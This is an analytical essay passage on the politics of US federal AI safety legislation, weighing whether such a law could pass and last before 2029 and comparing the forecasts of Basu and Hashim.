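Whether a law survives seems to depend as much on who benefits from it as on the original vote. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, when repeal would have left millions of people without health insurance. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 passed with wide support, but older people had to pay a new surtax for benefits that many thought they didn't need, and their opposition led Congress to repeal most of it. Having beneficiaries doesn't guarantee that a law will last, since Congress cut back the clean energy credits even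 though they benefited people in many Republican districts.

A law on catastrophic risk would have almost no visible beneficiaries, because nobody can point to an epidemic that a test prevented. It would therefore depend more than a health insurance law does on politicians in both parties willing to defend it. Biden's AI order had no such defenders among Republicans and lasted less than 15 months, although it was an executive order rather than a statute. Companies could also defend the law once they had paid to comply and wanted their rivals to do the same.

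Timing also weakens the case for making AI safety a Democratic cause now. A party that owns an issue passes laws on it mainly when it holds the White House, which Democrats can't do before January 2029. Even then, they would need 60 senators for most safety rules unless they changed the Senate's procedures. Before 2029, they need Republican votes, which a party campaign would put at risk.

Democrats could make AI safety a priority without claiming the issue as theirs alone. They could give a bill by Hawley or Obernolte floor time and let its Republican sponsors take the credit. They would then have to give up some of the electoral advantage Hickenlooper hopes for.

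### Whether to expect a law before 2029

In September 2026, Basu wrote that consensus on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable that year and probably through early 2029, whichever party won Congress. Trump wanted to build faster, Democrats disagreed about what to do, and any serious rules would have to get past Trump's veto. Basu added that political pressure might still produce narrow bipartisan measures.

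Hashim predicted nearly the opposite on the morning after the election. He expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He reasons that Democrats need the votes of only four Republican senators, that defeat will embolden Republicans to oppose Trump, and that lawmakers have less to fear from the industry's super PACs. He also thinks Trump might blame the advisers who led him to defeat, and AI companies might soften their opposition in case a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

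Four is the right number only if Trump signs. Hashim may also be too optimistic about the Republicans who remain. The members who lose in a landslide mostly hold competitive seats, which gives them the most reason to take moderate positions. Rogers and Husted had both moved closer to voters' views on AI or data centers, and neither will be in the Senate. Many surviving Republicans have more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat.

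Basu's forecast has weaknesses too. A law needs 60 senators and the president's signature, not consensus. The political scientist David Mayhew counted major laws from 1946 to 1990 and found almost as many per Congress when different parties held the presidency and Congress as when one party held both. The parties have moved further apart since then, so his finding is less reassuring now. Trump is also less predictable than his speeches suggest. He opposes safety laws, but in June his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

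A disaster could prove either forecast wrong. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Lawmakers had little time to read it, and only one senator voted against it.

Without such a shock, Basu is likely to be right about a ban on superintelligence or a general requirement for government approval. A narrower law has a better chance, especially one that made the largest developers report dangers and accept outside checks. Congress could attach it to the defense bill of December 2027. If that failed, the next defense bill would come up a year later, after the presidential election and weeks before Trump leaves office, when Republicans would again have less to fear from him.
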